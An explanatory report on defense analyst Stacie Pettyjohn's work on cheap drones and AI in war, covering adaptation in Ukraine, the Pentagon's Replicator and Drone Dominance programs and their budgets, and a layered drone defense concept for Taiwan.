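# Stacie Pettyjohn on how fast the Pentagon is adopting drones, AI and cheap expendable weapons

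## Ukraine: what cheap drones changed and how fast both sides adapted

Stacie Pettyjohn is an American political scientist who directs the Defense Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Since 2023 she has argued, often with co-authors, that the Pentagon (the U.S. Department of Defense, called the Department of War in some sources since September 2025) buys too few cheap uncrewed weapons and defenses against them, and buys them too slowly. She also argues that these weapons supplement missiles, artillery and crewed aircraft rather than replace them. Much of the evidence for both claims comes from the war that began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which she analyzed in *Evolution Not Revolution* (Pettyjohn 2024).

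Before CNAS, Pettyjohn spent more than ten years at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that works largely for the U.S. government, and co-directed its Center for Gaming from 2014 to 2020. The games are structured discussions in which experts play the sides in a hypothetical war. She combines them with defense budget data and case studies of recent conflicts. CNAS's supporters page lists individuals, corporations, foundations and governments. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, the arms maker Northrop Grumman, the State Department and the Smith Richardson Foundation each gave $500,000 or more in fiscal year 2020. Smith Richardson also supported the Ukraine study. Northrop Grumman builds bombers, so a CNAS analyst who finds that drones do not replace crewed aircraft can expect questions about the company's donation. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial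 control of its work.

### Terms

A drone, or uncrewed system, is an aircraft, boat or submarine with no one aboard, steered remotely or by its own software. A one-way attack drone, which Pettyjohn calls a kamikaze drone, destroys itself by crashing into its target.

An *exquisite* platform is a highly capable, expensive weapon that a military owns in small numbers. *How Far Behind is the US when it comes to Drone Warfare* (Plenzler, 2026) applies the word to the Predator and the Reaper, the multimillion-dollar American drones of the years after 9/11. An *attritable* weapon is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it in combat and replace it. One example is the DJI Mavic 3, a Chinese camera drone that both armies in Ukraine fly. *Affordable mass*, or precise mass, means large numbers of lower-cost weapons that make up for a small stock of expensive ones. Russia turned to affordable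 mass in 2022, when its long-range missiles ran low and it bought Iranian Shahed-136 attack drones at $20,000 to $30,000 each.

*Autonomy* is a weapon's ability to navigate, find a target or coordinate with others without a human steering it. In a modest form, software flies a drone the last stretch to a target its pilot has already picked, after jamming cuts the radio link. A *swarm* is many drones that coordinate their own behavior. In 2023 four Ukrainian drones flew together to hit a Russian mortar truck, but they were not a swarm, because people were steering them and the drones were not assigning targets among themselves.

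### What Pettyjohn studied

Pettyjohn sorts the war's drones into three types, based on whether they were built for military or civilian use and whether they are meant to return. Military drones, such as Russia's Orlan-10 surveillance aircraft and Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2, tend to have better sensors and some protection against jamming. Commercial drones are mostly quadcopters like the Mavic, which are easy to fly and easy to jam. Kamikaze drones, which fly only once, range from racing drones with explosives strapped on to the Shahed, which usually flies to coordinates its crew programs before launch, much like a cruise missile.

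Pettyjohn based *Evolution Not Revolution* (CNAS, 2024) on think-tank reports, journalism, confidential interviews with U.S. and NATO officials and outside experts, and footage that the two sides had posted online. She did no field research in Ukraine. The footage is part of a propaganda war and nearly all of it shows hits, so she took a video as proof that someone had used a certain drone against a certain target, but not as evidence of how often the drone worked. Some of her numbers also come from interested parties. The Ukrainian government reported how many Shaheds it shot down, and a company that makes drone detectors supplied the counts of commercial drones. The web version gives the survey period as February 2022 to August 2023, while the full text continues into September.

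### How an advantage disappears

Ukraine began the war short of military kamikaze drones, while Russia had the Lancet-3, which could find and hit a howitzer 25 miles away. Foreign donors gave Ukraine small batches, but the American Switchblade 300 performed poorly under Russian jamming. So Ukrainians loaded explosives onto racing drones, which pilots fly using goggles that show the view from the drone's camera (hence "first-person view", or FPV). In the first recorded case, in July 2022, a pilot flew one through the doorway of a house. By early 2023 Ukrainian troops were crashing them into moving vehicles.

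Ukrainian volunteers assembled FPV drones from readily available commercial parts for $400 to $700 each. Russian volunteers could buy the same parts, and they set up their own factories. Russian instructors cut pilot training to two weeks, while Ukrainian training took a month and three or four students in ten failed. By June 2023, Russian pilots were regularly attacking the vehicles of Ukraine's summer counteroffensive, including Leopard tanks and Bradleys, and volunteers on the two sides were making tens of thousands of FPV drones a month. Russian use had become routine about eleven months after the first recorded Ukrainian use. Ukraine had lost its lead, and any vehicle moving near the front, on either side, was in danger.

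Russia had caught up faster in quadcopters. Four detectors from the American company Edgesource picked up 2,624 different Ukrainian DJI drones and 284 Russian ones between June and December 2022. Between October 2022 and March 2023, they picked up 3,901 Ukrainian drones and 3,817 Russian ones. Because the two periods overlap, the Russian increase is steeper than it looks. At most 284 of the Russian drones in the second count can date from 2022, so the detectors must have picked up more than 3,500 for the first time between January and March 2023. Four detectors cover only a small part of the front, and a move by Russian units or by the detectors themselves could explain part of the rise. Still, the Russian Defense Ministry had obstructed soldiers who tried to get quadcopters until September 2022, and volunteers did most of the work of catching up.

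Ukraine could not match Russia's Orlans and Lancets in this period because they need military technology that is not sold openly. Russia did not try to copy the explosive drone boats that Ukraine sent against the Black Sea Fleet. Still, the two sides generally copied each other quickly, and Pettyjohn has since cited this pattern to warn that the United States cannot rely on out-innovating China.

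Later rounds of adaptation have been quicker. An FPV drone falls to the ground when a jammer breaks its radio link, so Ukraine worked on lock-on software. Defense.info's account of Robbin Laird's 2026 book on drone warfare describes another solution, a spool of fiber-optic thread that connects the drone to its pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia has kept redesigning the Shahed, which it calls the Geran. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, parallel factories run competing design programs, fit Chinese commercial electronics and adopt improvised changes as standard parts. On *The Future of War*, a September 2026 podcast from the British defense institute RUSI, retired U.S. general David Petraeus described weekly software updates in Ukraine and new hardware every few weeks.

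### Resiliency through reconstitution

Pettyjohn cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Losses on this scale would ruin an ordinary air force. In mid-2022, the average Ukrainian quadcopter lasted three flights and the average military drone six.

An army in that position can harden each drone against jamming, which raises the price and may not work, or it can buy more unhardened drones. Both armies mostly bought more. Pettyjohn calls this approach "resiliency through reconstitution". Individual drones are fragile, but the force can keep watching and striking at a distance as long as factories and volunteers replace drones about as fast as the enemy destroys them.

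Russia's ability to replace drones also affected whether Ukraine shot at them. Russia ran low on Orlan-10 drones in mid-2022 and then raised production. A year later, Ukrainian crews often let an Orlan pass because an interceptor (a missile, rocket or drone that destroys an incoming missile or drone) was scarcer and more expensive than the Orlan, and Russia would send another anyway. Orlans therefore kept watching Ukrainian positions behind the front, largely undisturbed.

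Prices explain how much failure the cheap end can absorb. These are Pettyjohn's figures:

| Weapon | Use | Price of one |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Troops and vehicles within about six miles | $400–700 |
| Switchblade 300 | Exposed troops | at least $6,000 |
| Shahed-136 | Cities, power plants and other distant fixed targets | $20,000–30,000 |
| Lancet-3 | Howitzers and air defenses | $35,000 |
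| Ukrainian drone boat | Ships and harbors | about $250,000 |
| Javelin missile (not a drone) | Tanks | $368,778 |

Ukrainian operators said that their FPV drones hit about half the time. Pettyjohn thought they missed more often than not, and a hit usually disables a tank at best. If, pessimistically, one drone in ten hits and a tank takes ten hits to destroy, destroying it takes a hundred drones. They would cost $40,000 to $70,000, still less than a fifth of the price of one Javelin. This estimate excludes the skilled pilots, who can't be mass-produced, and the time needed for a hundred flights, during which the tank can keep firing.

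### Evolution or revolution

Military theorists speak of a "revolution in military affairs" when new technology, together with new ways of fighting and organizing, overturns the old kind of war. Pettyjohn used a test from the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, in which combat effectiveness rises dramatically, often tenfold or more, and old weapons, methods and organizations become obsolete. She concluded that drones in Ukraine had not come close to meeting this test.

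People flew nearly all of the drones. If each attacking drone needs its own pilot and the pilots coordinate by hand, the number that can attack at once is limited. Both armies used "stacks", in which one drone watches from high up, a lower one confirms the coordinates, an FPV drone or a howitzer strikes, and a drone overhead checks the damage. A stack is a complete kill chain (finding, identifying, tracking and attacking a target, then checking the result), with people at each step.

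The networks were also limited. Soldiers entered sightings by hand into Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map, and uploaded drone footage daily, too late to shoot at moving targets. Headquarters and front-line units often kept their information to themselves. Local targeting could be much faster. Ukrainian crews using Kropyva, an app that matches guns to targets, could fire as little as 30 seconds after getting coordinates from a drone.

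An FPV drone carried three to five pounds of explosives at most. Artillery shells hit harder and guns fire them in rapid salvos, so Pettyjohn argued that drones were most valuable for helping artillery crews aim. Both sides claimed to use AI to help drones hit their targets, but she judged in 2024 that this use was probably limited.

Some of this is now out of date. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister in 2019 and 2020, writes in an April article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that Delta now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers' reports, and that the time from sighting to shot is down to minutes, sometimes seconds. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, and Petraeus now speaks of about 8 million a year. The claim that drones mainly support artillery has held up least well. Drone units make up a fifth of Ukraine's force and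 cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties, according to Zagorodnyuk (2026) in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. Petraeus attributes nearly 90 percent of Russia's killed and wounded on the front line to drones. Both men advocate the change they describe, and their figures cover only Russian losses, but the figures are hard to reconcile with that claim.

Her point about pilots has held up better. Zagorodnyuk himself calls fully autonomous weapons immature and says autonomy supplements human judgment more often than it replaces it, though investment in computer vision, target recognition and navigation without GPS is unprecedented. Meanwhile, people have been controlling drones over longer distances. Russian crews steered long-range drones live over Starlink, the commercial satellite network, until Ukraine got that use restricted in February 2026.

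Zagorodnyuk also argues that this is a revolution, but by a different test, which is whether established doctrines have stopped producing the results armies expect. Western armies plan to win control of the air and then maneuver beneath it. In Ukraine, an air force could control the sky at high altitude and still leave the troops below exposed to thousands of small drones flying a few hundred meters up. Soldiers who gather in large numbers are attacked before they reach the enemy, so Russia now often advances in groups of only a few soldiers. Zagorodnyuk agrees that Ukraine still needs artillery and armor, but he doesn't think this weakens his argument, because earlier revolutions didn't make every older weapon redundant either.

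The skeptics' best argument is that the war in Ukraine is unusual. In Foreign Affairs, the airpower analyst Justin Bronk pointed out that neither side has air superiority and that both lost much of their armor and many of their best units early. Small drones do well against infantry moving slowly through minefields, and an army with a working air force might never fight that way. Zagorodnyuk counters by citing Iran's drone attacks on U.S. and Gulf forces in 2026. Mandle (2026), writing for the U.S. Army War College's online journal, still sides with Pettyjohn and calls drones an evolution within the larger information revolution, though full autonomy might change that. In NCUO's *The Unmanned Systems Fight in Ukraine*, an adviser who spent two years training Ukrainian forces rejected Pettyjohn's conclusion outright and noted that her paper had circulated widely in the U.S. Air Force.

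Pettyjohn and Zagorodnyuk disagree less than their titles suggest. She allowed that Ukraine might be the early stage of a revolution, and he says the transformation is in its early stages. She observed that drones gave neither side a decisive edge, but this is weak evidence against a revolution, because a weapon that both armies have can change how they fight without helping either to win, as the machine gun did in the First World War. Her stronger argument was that armies seldom reorganize in the middle of a war, but evidence from Ukraine now weakens it. Ukraine has built a drone force with a fifth of its personnel, and its brigades repair, modify and partly build their own aircraft. No one has shown the tenfold gain in effectiveness that Krepinevich's standard requires, so by that standard the case remains open. *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?* (Horowitz, Pettyjohn and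 colleagues, October 2026) discusses whether such a revolution is under way.

Her CNAS colleague Paul Scharre, who reviewed the 2024 study before publication, argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026) that drones and AI are transforming warfare and that the United States will not have the lead in them that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. The FPV drone supports the second claim, since Russia copied it in less than a year using parts that anyone could buy.

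## Replicator and its successors: why the Pentagon buys drones slowly

By the summer of 2023, both armies in Ukraine relied on cheap drones, while many American units had no modern drones at all. In late August, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems in "multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months. The systems were mainly for the Pacific, where Hicks wanted to offset the size of China's military.

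### The gap between prototype and purchase

*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insiders' history of Replicator (Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter). The initiative grew out of a map of the Pentagon's innovation system that Hicks had ordered in 2021. The map showed several "valleys of death", points where a promising technology dies because nobody funds the next step. One lies between basic research and advanced development, and another between a working prototype and a regular budget line. By 2023 Hicks thought the worst was between prototype and large-scale production, and she meant Replicator to get drones across it.

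She had to do this without new money. The Pentagon had already sent Congress its fiscal 2024 budget, and in July 2023 Senate appropriators had objected in writing to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programs between budgets. So her team took money from existing programs that would not spend it in time. It added flexible funds from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and planned to request the second year's money in the fiscal 2025 budget. The total was about $1 billion over two years.

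C4ISRNET (2023) interviewed dozens of executives, investors and officials that December, 20 months before Replicator's deadline, and found that the program had not yet led companies to raise production or venture capitalists to make new investments.

### What had arrived by August 2025

The Pentagon classifies both Replicator's target and the number of drones delivered. The best public evidence comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the program's first phase until about June 2025. At an August 2025 panel, Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said that by the time he left, the team had delivered hundreds of drones to troops and put thousands more on contract. The next month, the Congressional Research Service, which analyzes policy for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds" by summer 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). The service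 attributed this to one former defense official, so both figures may come from the same person. Allen also left about two months before the deadline, while manufacturers were still producing drones.

Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025 and that they "cannot say for sure" whether it met the goal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that it had made "enormous strides toward" fielding thousands, a weaker claim than saying it had fielded them. Replicator most likely fell short, though by how much is unknown.

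People who worked on the program disagree about the cause. Some told The Washington Times that the purchasing system could not get from contract to delivery in two years. Others blamed DIU for favoring new firms that had only prototypes, and one former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as a Biden project and neglected it. Most of them spoke anonymously, and many have a stake in the answer. At the Brookings event, Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, conceded part of the complaint about new firms, saying her team had knowingly bet on novel systems that might not be produced in volume in time, because it also wanted a wider range of suppliers.

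The program's defenders reply that its main purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys, and they have some evidence. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had won awards, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. Replicator gave it Switchblade 600 attack drones and two kinds of surveillance drone, and in exercises they became some of its most lethal systems. The brigade's staff then spent an hour listing the drones' faults. Allen thought land forces probably needed ten times what Replicator delivered.

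It is harder to tell whether Replicator changed the system. Congress put far more money into cheap drones in July 2025, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that $4 billion to $8 billion of it goes to expanding what Replicator began. But lawmakers had been watching Ukraine for three years and might have spent the money without Replicator.

### Who should build the factories

About a week after the Replicator announcement, Andrew Metrick, a fellow in Pettyjohn's program at CNAS, warned that industry was not set up to build the drones. Metrick (2023), in *For Replicator to work, the Pentagon needs to directly help with production*, argues that drones for the Pacific have to fly much farther than those in Ukraine, so they are larger, cost more and need military parts with no civilian market. A company that builds a plant for them might sell a few thousand over two years and then nothing. The investment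 makes no sense without high profit margins, very cheap capital or some long-term use for the plant.

Metrick proposed that the government own the factories and let contractors run them. The United States already makes the F-35 fighter this way, in a government plant first built for Second World War bombers. He suggested expanding a military repair depot, reclaiming an old military site or converting a disused car factory. He found it hard to imagine this costing more than $5 billion, five times Replicator's whole budget.

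In *For Replicator to succeed, the government must stay out of the production business*, Decker and Sheinbaum answered that Replicator should rely on American free enterprise and not imitate China's command economy. C4ISRNET's interviews three months later confirmed Metrick's prediction that private investors would hold back. But they don't show that his remedy was the right one, because a firm multiyear order would also give companies a reason to build.

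### The successors

In 2025 Hegseth's Pentagon split the work, moving Replicator's original drone effort to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG, which some reports call the Defense Autonomous Working Group) under Special Operations Command. In December 2025, Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* quoted Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander in the Pacific, as saying that his forces were exercising with the equipment at secluded sites. The group concentrates on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate Drone Dominance Program buys the small ones. This division came up again at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026.

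Drone Dominance has $1.1 billion and runs as four competitions, called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly and score the companies' drones. The original plan, set out in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, was to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. In the first round, the Pentagon would buy 30,000 from 12 companies at $5,000 each. By the last round, it would buy 150,000 from five companies at $2,300 each.

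Those targets have slipped. Owen West (2026), who now directs DIU, told senators early in the year that the Pentagon intended to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. By June it was aiming for a final price of about $3,000 each.

Deliveries started slowly too. In early March, program manager Travis Metz said the winners of the first Gauntlet would deliver 30,000 drones within five months (DefenseScoop, 2026). The latest public count, from mid-June, is in the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. The military had accepted a first batch of undisclosed size, and companies had shipped nearly 2,000 more drones. Those 2,000 were about 7 percent of the order, and about two-thirds of the five months had passed. Production may have sped up over the summer, since officials spoke of thousands more on the way and planned to order another 60,000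 in September.

At the end of June 2026 Hegseth put nearly all of this under one office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. According to Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, the office's head reports to the deputy secretary, decides whether a drone program moves to the next stage of development, can order the services to shift money between programs, and can stop any system from reaching troops. The office absorbs the DAWG and the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, but the services keep the largest programs, such as the Air Force's robotic wingmen for fighter jets. DIU depended on the services to do most of Replicator's buying, and some of them disliked the program. The power to move their money addresses that weakness, but it doesn't make factories produce faster.

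The sums have grown enormously. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for drones and related work in fiscal 2027, and in October Hegseth sought roughly $50 billion more through reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget measures outside the annual spending bills. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the first figure:

| Purpose | Fiscal 2027 request |
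|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Drones that work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Less than a third of the money would buy drones. Hegseth called the extra $50 billion a one-time investment and spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems this year. Drone Dominance's first two orders would total 90,000, so most of the systems Hegseth described would have to come from other programs.

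### Pettyjohn's explanation

On a July episode of The Indicator, NPR's economics podcast, Pettyjohn gave "three big reasons" the United States is falling behind (announced in CNAS's *Why the US Is Losing the Drone War*, 2026). She discussed the causes at length the next month on NPR's Fresh Air, in *Why does the U.S. military seem stymied in the war with Iran?* (2026).

One cause is that the Pentagon, as Pettyjohn put it, "likes its gold-plated" weapons. A new program usually aims for a weapon that is faster, stealthier or longer-ranged than one the military already owns. A cheap drone is worse on nearly every such measure, and its advantage is how many the same money buys. A CNAS colleague had made a related point to Congress in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), that officials instinctively add requirements and protection to a design, and each addition raises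 the price until the weapon is no longer cheap enough to lose.

Pettyjohn also said that Ukrainians try risky ideas because their country is under attack, while a peacetime military is more conservative. She added that when orders for missiles jump from year to year, production lines sit idle and skilled workers leave. Drone makers may face the same problem, since they have the same main customer.

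U.S. forces also cannot use Chinese components in their drones, and Pettyjohn estimated that Chinese companies such as DJI hold 70 or 80 percent of the commercial small-drone market. As a result, American firms pay more for parts, and because they lack the Chinese companies' experience, they build worse drones.

In the first Gauntlet, the British company Skycutter and the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall outscored their American competitors with an FPV drone they had redesigned to remove every Chinese part, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Skycutter says SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month. At that rate, SkyFall could fill the Pentagon's 30,000-drone order in about eight days, though perhaps not with the redesigned model. A Skycutter representative called many of the rival entries "quite overengineered", which fits Pettyjohn's complaint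 about gold plating.

Drone Dominance pays about $5,000 for a drone, roughly ten times what Ukrainian volunteers were spending on theirs in 2023. The parts rule's share of that difference is hard to estimate, because some of it must come from small production runs and a more capable aircraft. The rule also protects supply, since a military that relied on Chinese motors and batteries would lose access to them at the start of a war with China.

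### Late budgets

When Hegseth promised in November 2025 to buy weapons at "speed and volume", CNAS replied that Congress would first have to pass budgets on time. CNAS's *Budgetary Own Goals Undermine “Speed and Volume”* (2025) found that 16 of the 17 fiscal years it examined began with a shutdown or a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government at the previous year's level. The Pentagon spent a total of 6.5 of those 17 years without regular appropriations.

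Suppose the Army wants to start buying a new drone on October 1, the first day of the fiscal year, but Congress has passed only a continuing resolution, which largely holds each budget line at last year's amount. Last year's budget had no line for this drone, so the Army has no money for it, and continuing resolutions generally bar new programs anyway. If the Army already buys the drone, it can keep buying at last year's rate but usually can't double the order. In either case, the Army has to wait to start or expand its purchases until Congress passes a full-year budget, perhaps in March.

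While a continuing resolution delays the contract, the company that makes the drone has to decide whether to build a factory. A publicly traded company normally needs a contract to justify the cost to its shareholders. If it builds anyway, it pays for idle machines and for workers who may leave. It loses little by waiting, because its competitors have no contract either. After several years of these delays, it is less willing to build even once a budget is signed. Small parts makers are worse off because they have less money to survive a delay.

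Hicks's team had planned to pay for Replicator's second year through the fiscal 2025 budget, but the Pentagon spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution. No public record shows how many drones this delayed.

Kumar disagrees about how much money matters. She told the Brookings audience that Replicator's founders thought the problem was culture much more than budgets or legal authority, and that the Pentagon had funds it was failing to spend. Drone Dominance offers a rough test, because its money came from the July 2025 reconciliation law and did not depend on the annual budget. The Pentagon went from the first test flights in February to announcing orders in March, but by mid-June companies had shipped only a small part of the order. So reliable money seems to speed up contracting, as CNAS argues, but it can't quickly make up for years in which companies had little reason to build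 factories. A one-time $50 billion would have the same limit unless companies expected more orders to follow.

### Other diagnoses

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in October 2023 that he saw little evidence the Pentagon could field thousands of useful drones in two years (*Outside Perspectives on the DoD's Replicator Program*). He was probably right, but he thought production was the lesser problem. China is close to the likely battlefield and can put out targets more cheaply than the United States can hit them, so an American military that competes on numbers alone will always be catching up. Clark wanted forces that China could not predict.

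To get them, Clark would start with a problem a commander has now and combine existing drones to solve it. The Pentagon normally imagines a future war, writes requirements for it and spends years developing a machine to meet them. He compared the choice to one facing the owner of a parcel warehouse. The owner can try to build a robot that does everything a worker does, which has mostly failed, or buy simple carts to carry boxes and reorganize the work around them, leaving people to recognize and pick up odd-shaped parcels. He thought the Air Force could, for instance, use its robotic wingmen to jam enemy radar from close by, which requires less capable software than dodging missiles and dropping bombs. Clark and Patt made the same case against the Pentagon's habit of building everything from scratch.

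Hicks's team did some of this when it asked the Pacific command what it needed and bought existing systems such as the Switchblade. Clark's approach avoids years of development, but it doesn't solve Metrick's problem, because someone still has to manufacture the drones in quantity. Kumar recalled that when Replicator chose the Switchblade, its maker was producing it in single digits.

Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about large numbers of drones. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, written for RAND, Pettyjohn's former employer, they write that cheap, adaptable drones in large quantities could let the United States deter or defeat an enemy with bigger forces. They advise the Pentagon to change its doctrine, training, personnel, facilities, policy and culture together. The advice seems sound, but it is hard to act on because they don't tell officials which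 to change first.

Pettyjohn said on Fresh Air that Ukrainians sent to NATO courses have told her for years that the exercises were unrealistic. This is partly because the United States and many European countries restrict jamming at home, since it disrupts civilian aircraft and phone GPS. Soldiers who have never flown a drone through jamming will have trouble using the ones the Pentagon is buying, however fast factories deliver them.

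### AI software

Pettyjohn has said little publicly about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI software. Fresh Air introduced her as an analyst of AI among other technologies, but the interview covered only missiles, drones, bases and diplomacy. Her point about pilots in Ukraine applies here because, without better software, the Pentagon could buy 200,000 small drones but be able to fly only a fraction of them together.

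Replicator's managers reached a similar view. Kumar said that thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander trying to direct them all, so her team spent much of its money on data libraries and software for command and autonomy. Allen said Ukrainians sent out software updates in days or weeks, while the Defense Department typically took months or years.

Hicks and Sherman describe how the Pentagon prepared to use AI. In 2021 Hicks ordered the department's scattered offices to make their data shareable, then sent small teams of AI specialists to the regional commands. By the end of 2022 the Pentagon had a chief digital and AI officer and contracts with four cloud computing companies. These steps don't show how many units use AI in their daily work. The new drone office is now responsible for swarming software as well as aircraft. The $4.5 billion for drones that work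 together is about 8 percent of the fiscal 2027 request.

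## Taiwan: the case for cheap drones and the problem of distance

The Pentagon wants cheap drones mainly for a possible war with China over Taiwan, an island that China claims, about 170 km off its coast. Pettyjohn and two CNAS colleagues, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell, studied how drones would affect such a war. They concluded in *Swarms over the Strait* (CNAS, 2024) that China was better placed to use drones than the United States or Taiwan.

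The three built a dataset of countries' efforts to acquire military drones, and of actual transfers, from January 1995 to September 2023. They also compared the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. In Libya, Chinese-made drones supported General Khalifa Haftar's 2019 offensive against Tripoli, which failed after Turkey gave the government there drones and air defenses. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian air defenses in 2020. All three wars took place mainly on land, between forces fairly close to each other, so the argument about the Pacific rests largely on a tabletop exercise in which the team worked out how each side might use drones during an invasion. Such an exercise can expose problems but can't show how likely either side is to win.

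### Range, price and numbers

The exercise exposed the problem of distance. A Ukrainian pilot can launch a drone from a few miles behind the front, but an American drone would have to fly more than 1,700 miles (2,700 km) from Guam, or 400 miles (640 km) from the northern Philippines, according to The Maritime Executive, a shipping news site. Longer flights require more fuel, and therefore a bigger, more expensive airframe and engine. Carrying 10 pounds across the Taiwan Strait generally takes a gasoline-powered drone weighing several hundred pounds, according to an article for CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, while a light battery-powered drone could carry the same load from a hiding place on Taiwan to a ship nearby.

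A commander with $10 million could buy 14,000 to 25,000 FPV drones at the $400 to $700 that Ukrainian volunteers paid, but these have a range of only 5 to 10 km. For attacks far out in the Strait, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, want a drone like the Shahed that can fly at least 300 km. At the Shahed's price of $20,000 to $30,000, the commander could buy 333 to 500. The total weight of explosives would be roughly similar, because each long-range drone carries 50 to 100 kg and each FPV drone a few pounds. But the commander would have about 98 percent fewer drones and would run out after far fewer losses.

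A drone for this job would probably cost more than a Shahed. The Shahed usually flies to fixed coordinates, but a drone that attacks moving ships needs a sensor to find them. American and Taiwanese manufacturers also have to avoid Chinese parts. Ethan Kessler, who investigated Taiwan's drone industry for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that a budget passed in May 2026 included about $1.1 billion for 2,032 American Altius drones. That is about $540,000 each, though the sum may also cover launchers and training. At that price, $10 million buys 18. Range explains only part of the cost, since the Shahed flies far and is still fairly cheap. Sensors, non-Chinese parts and small production runs can make a Western drone many times more expensive.

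The United States could avoid the long flight by storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war. Pettyjohn's team thought Washington should consider this, since delivering them once war begins would be dangerous and would tie up scarce transport. But China might treat delivering drones there beforehand as a provocation.

### The recommended mix

Pettyjohn and her co-authors advised the Pentagon to buy three main kinds of drone:

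- "Good enough" long-range drones, which find targets and strike them, in numbers large enough to absorb heavy losses.
- One-way attack drones with fairly simple autonomy, which overwhelm the air defenses of an invasion fleet.
- A smaller number of stealthy drones, which watch heavily defended areas and pass locations to crews firing long-range missiles.

They also expected the Air Force to need more sophisticated drones to fly alongside its fighters.

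In *America's Eroding Airpower* (2025), an article for Foreign Affairs, Pettyjohn argued that cheap drones should supplement advanced aircraft. The American fleet is shrinking, and Chinese and Russian air defenses force it to rely on expensive missiles fired from far away. Cheap drones and missiles would make up the numbers, but a stealthy bomber can cross defended airspace, destroy several targets in one mission and return, which a one-way drone can't do. She worried that the Pentagon was favoring drones over new fighters, and she expected the Trump administration to keep the fighter programs on hold. Eleven days later, however, the administration chose Boeing to build the Air Force's new fighter, the F-47.

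### China's lead

In 2024 China had a large, varied fleet of fairly inexpensive drones and could launch them from nearby. The United States and Taiwan had too few drones and lacked the right types. Pettyjohn's team also warned against relying on American inventiveness, since Russia had adapted to Ukraine's new ideas and then produced more drones than Ukraine.

Ukraine has since expanded production to millions of drones a year, whereas Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that Taiwan can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small ones. The warning about China still holds, because China has a much larger civilian industry to draw on than Russia did. Kessler notes that owners had registered 3.29 million drones with China's aviation authority by the end of 2025. Most of these are small civilian aircraft that could not carry a useful weapon across the Strait, so the figure is better evidence of how many drones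 Chinese factories could make for the military than of how many the military has now.

China's software was less impressive. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) reports that China had largely lagged behind the leading military powers in swarm research, though Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 show that it intends to speed up. Distance can also hurt China, because its drones would have to cross the Strait and then search for hidden launchers, while the defenders would be looking for ships in open water.

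### Hellscape

Pettyjohn and Campbell's 2026 plan relies on this advantage for the defender. In June 2024 Admiral Paparo said he wanted to turn the Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, partly to give other American forces time to arrive. Pettyjohn and Campbell kept the name but assigned the task to Taiwan, whose soldiers could launch cheap short-range drones from their own shore. The plan extends an older "porcupine" strategy, under which Taiwan would rely on many small, mobile weapons that are hard to find. Its layout comes from a 2009 RAND study.

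Taiwan's forces would first hide from a missile bombardment that they could not stop. They would then attack the invasion fleet in four layers:

Between 80 and 40 km offshore, long-range attack drones, decoys, antiship missiles, drone boats and underwater drones would strike at about the same time. An aerial drone would probably not sink a ship, but it could wreck its radar or communications and put the ship out of action for days. Chinese crews would also use up interceptors on cheap drones and decoys, and even a destroyer carries a limited number.

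**Between 40 and 5 km from shore**, the large amphibious ships would stop and launch landing craft, which have guns but lack the warships' air defenses. Mines would slow the landing craft and force them into predictable lanes, where salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones would hit them from several directions. Drones would lay new mines as the Chinese cleared the old ones. Taiwan's existing mines weigh 600 to 1,000 kg, too much for most drones, so it would have to develop a 50 to 100 kg mine. To attack Chinese aircraft, it would also need missiles that circle overhead until they find a target, as one Iranian model does.

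In the last 5 km before the beach, the defenders could now see their targets. A landing craft moving at 15 knots would take about 11 minutes to reach the beach, and a hovercraft at 60 knots less than three. Soldiers on shore would attack with FPV drones, guided rockets costing $15,000 to $20,000 each, and a few Hellfire missiles costing $50,000 to $100,000 each.

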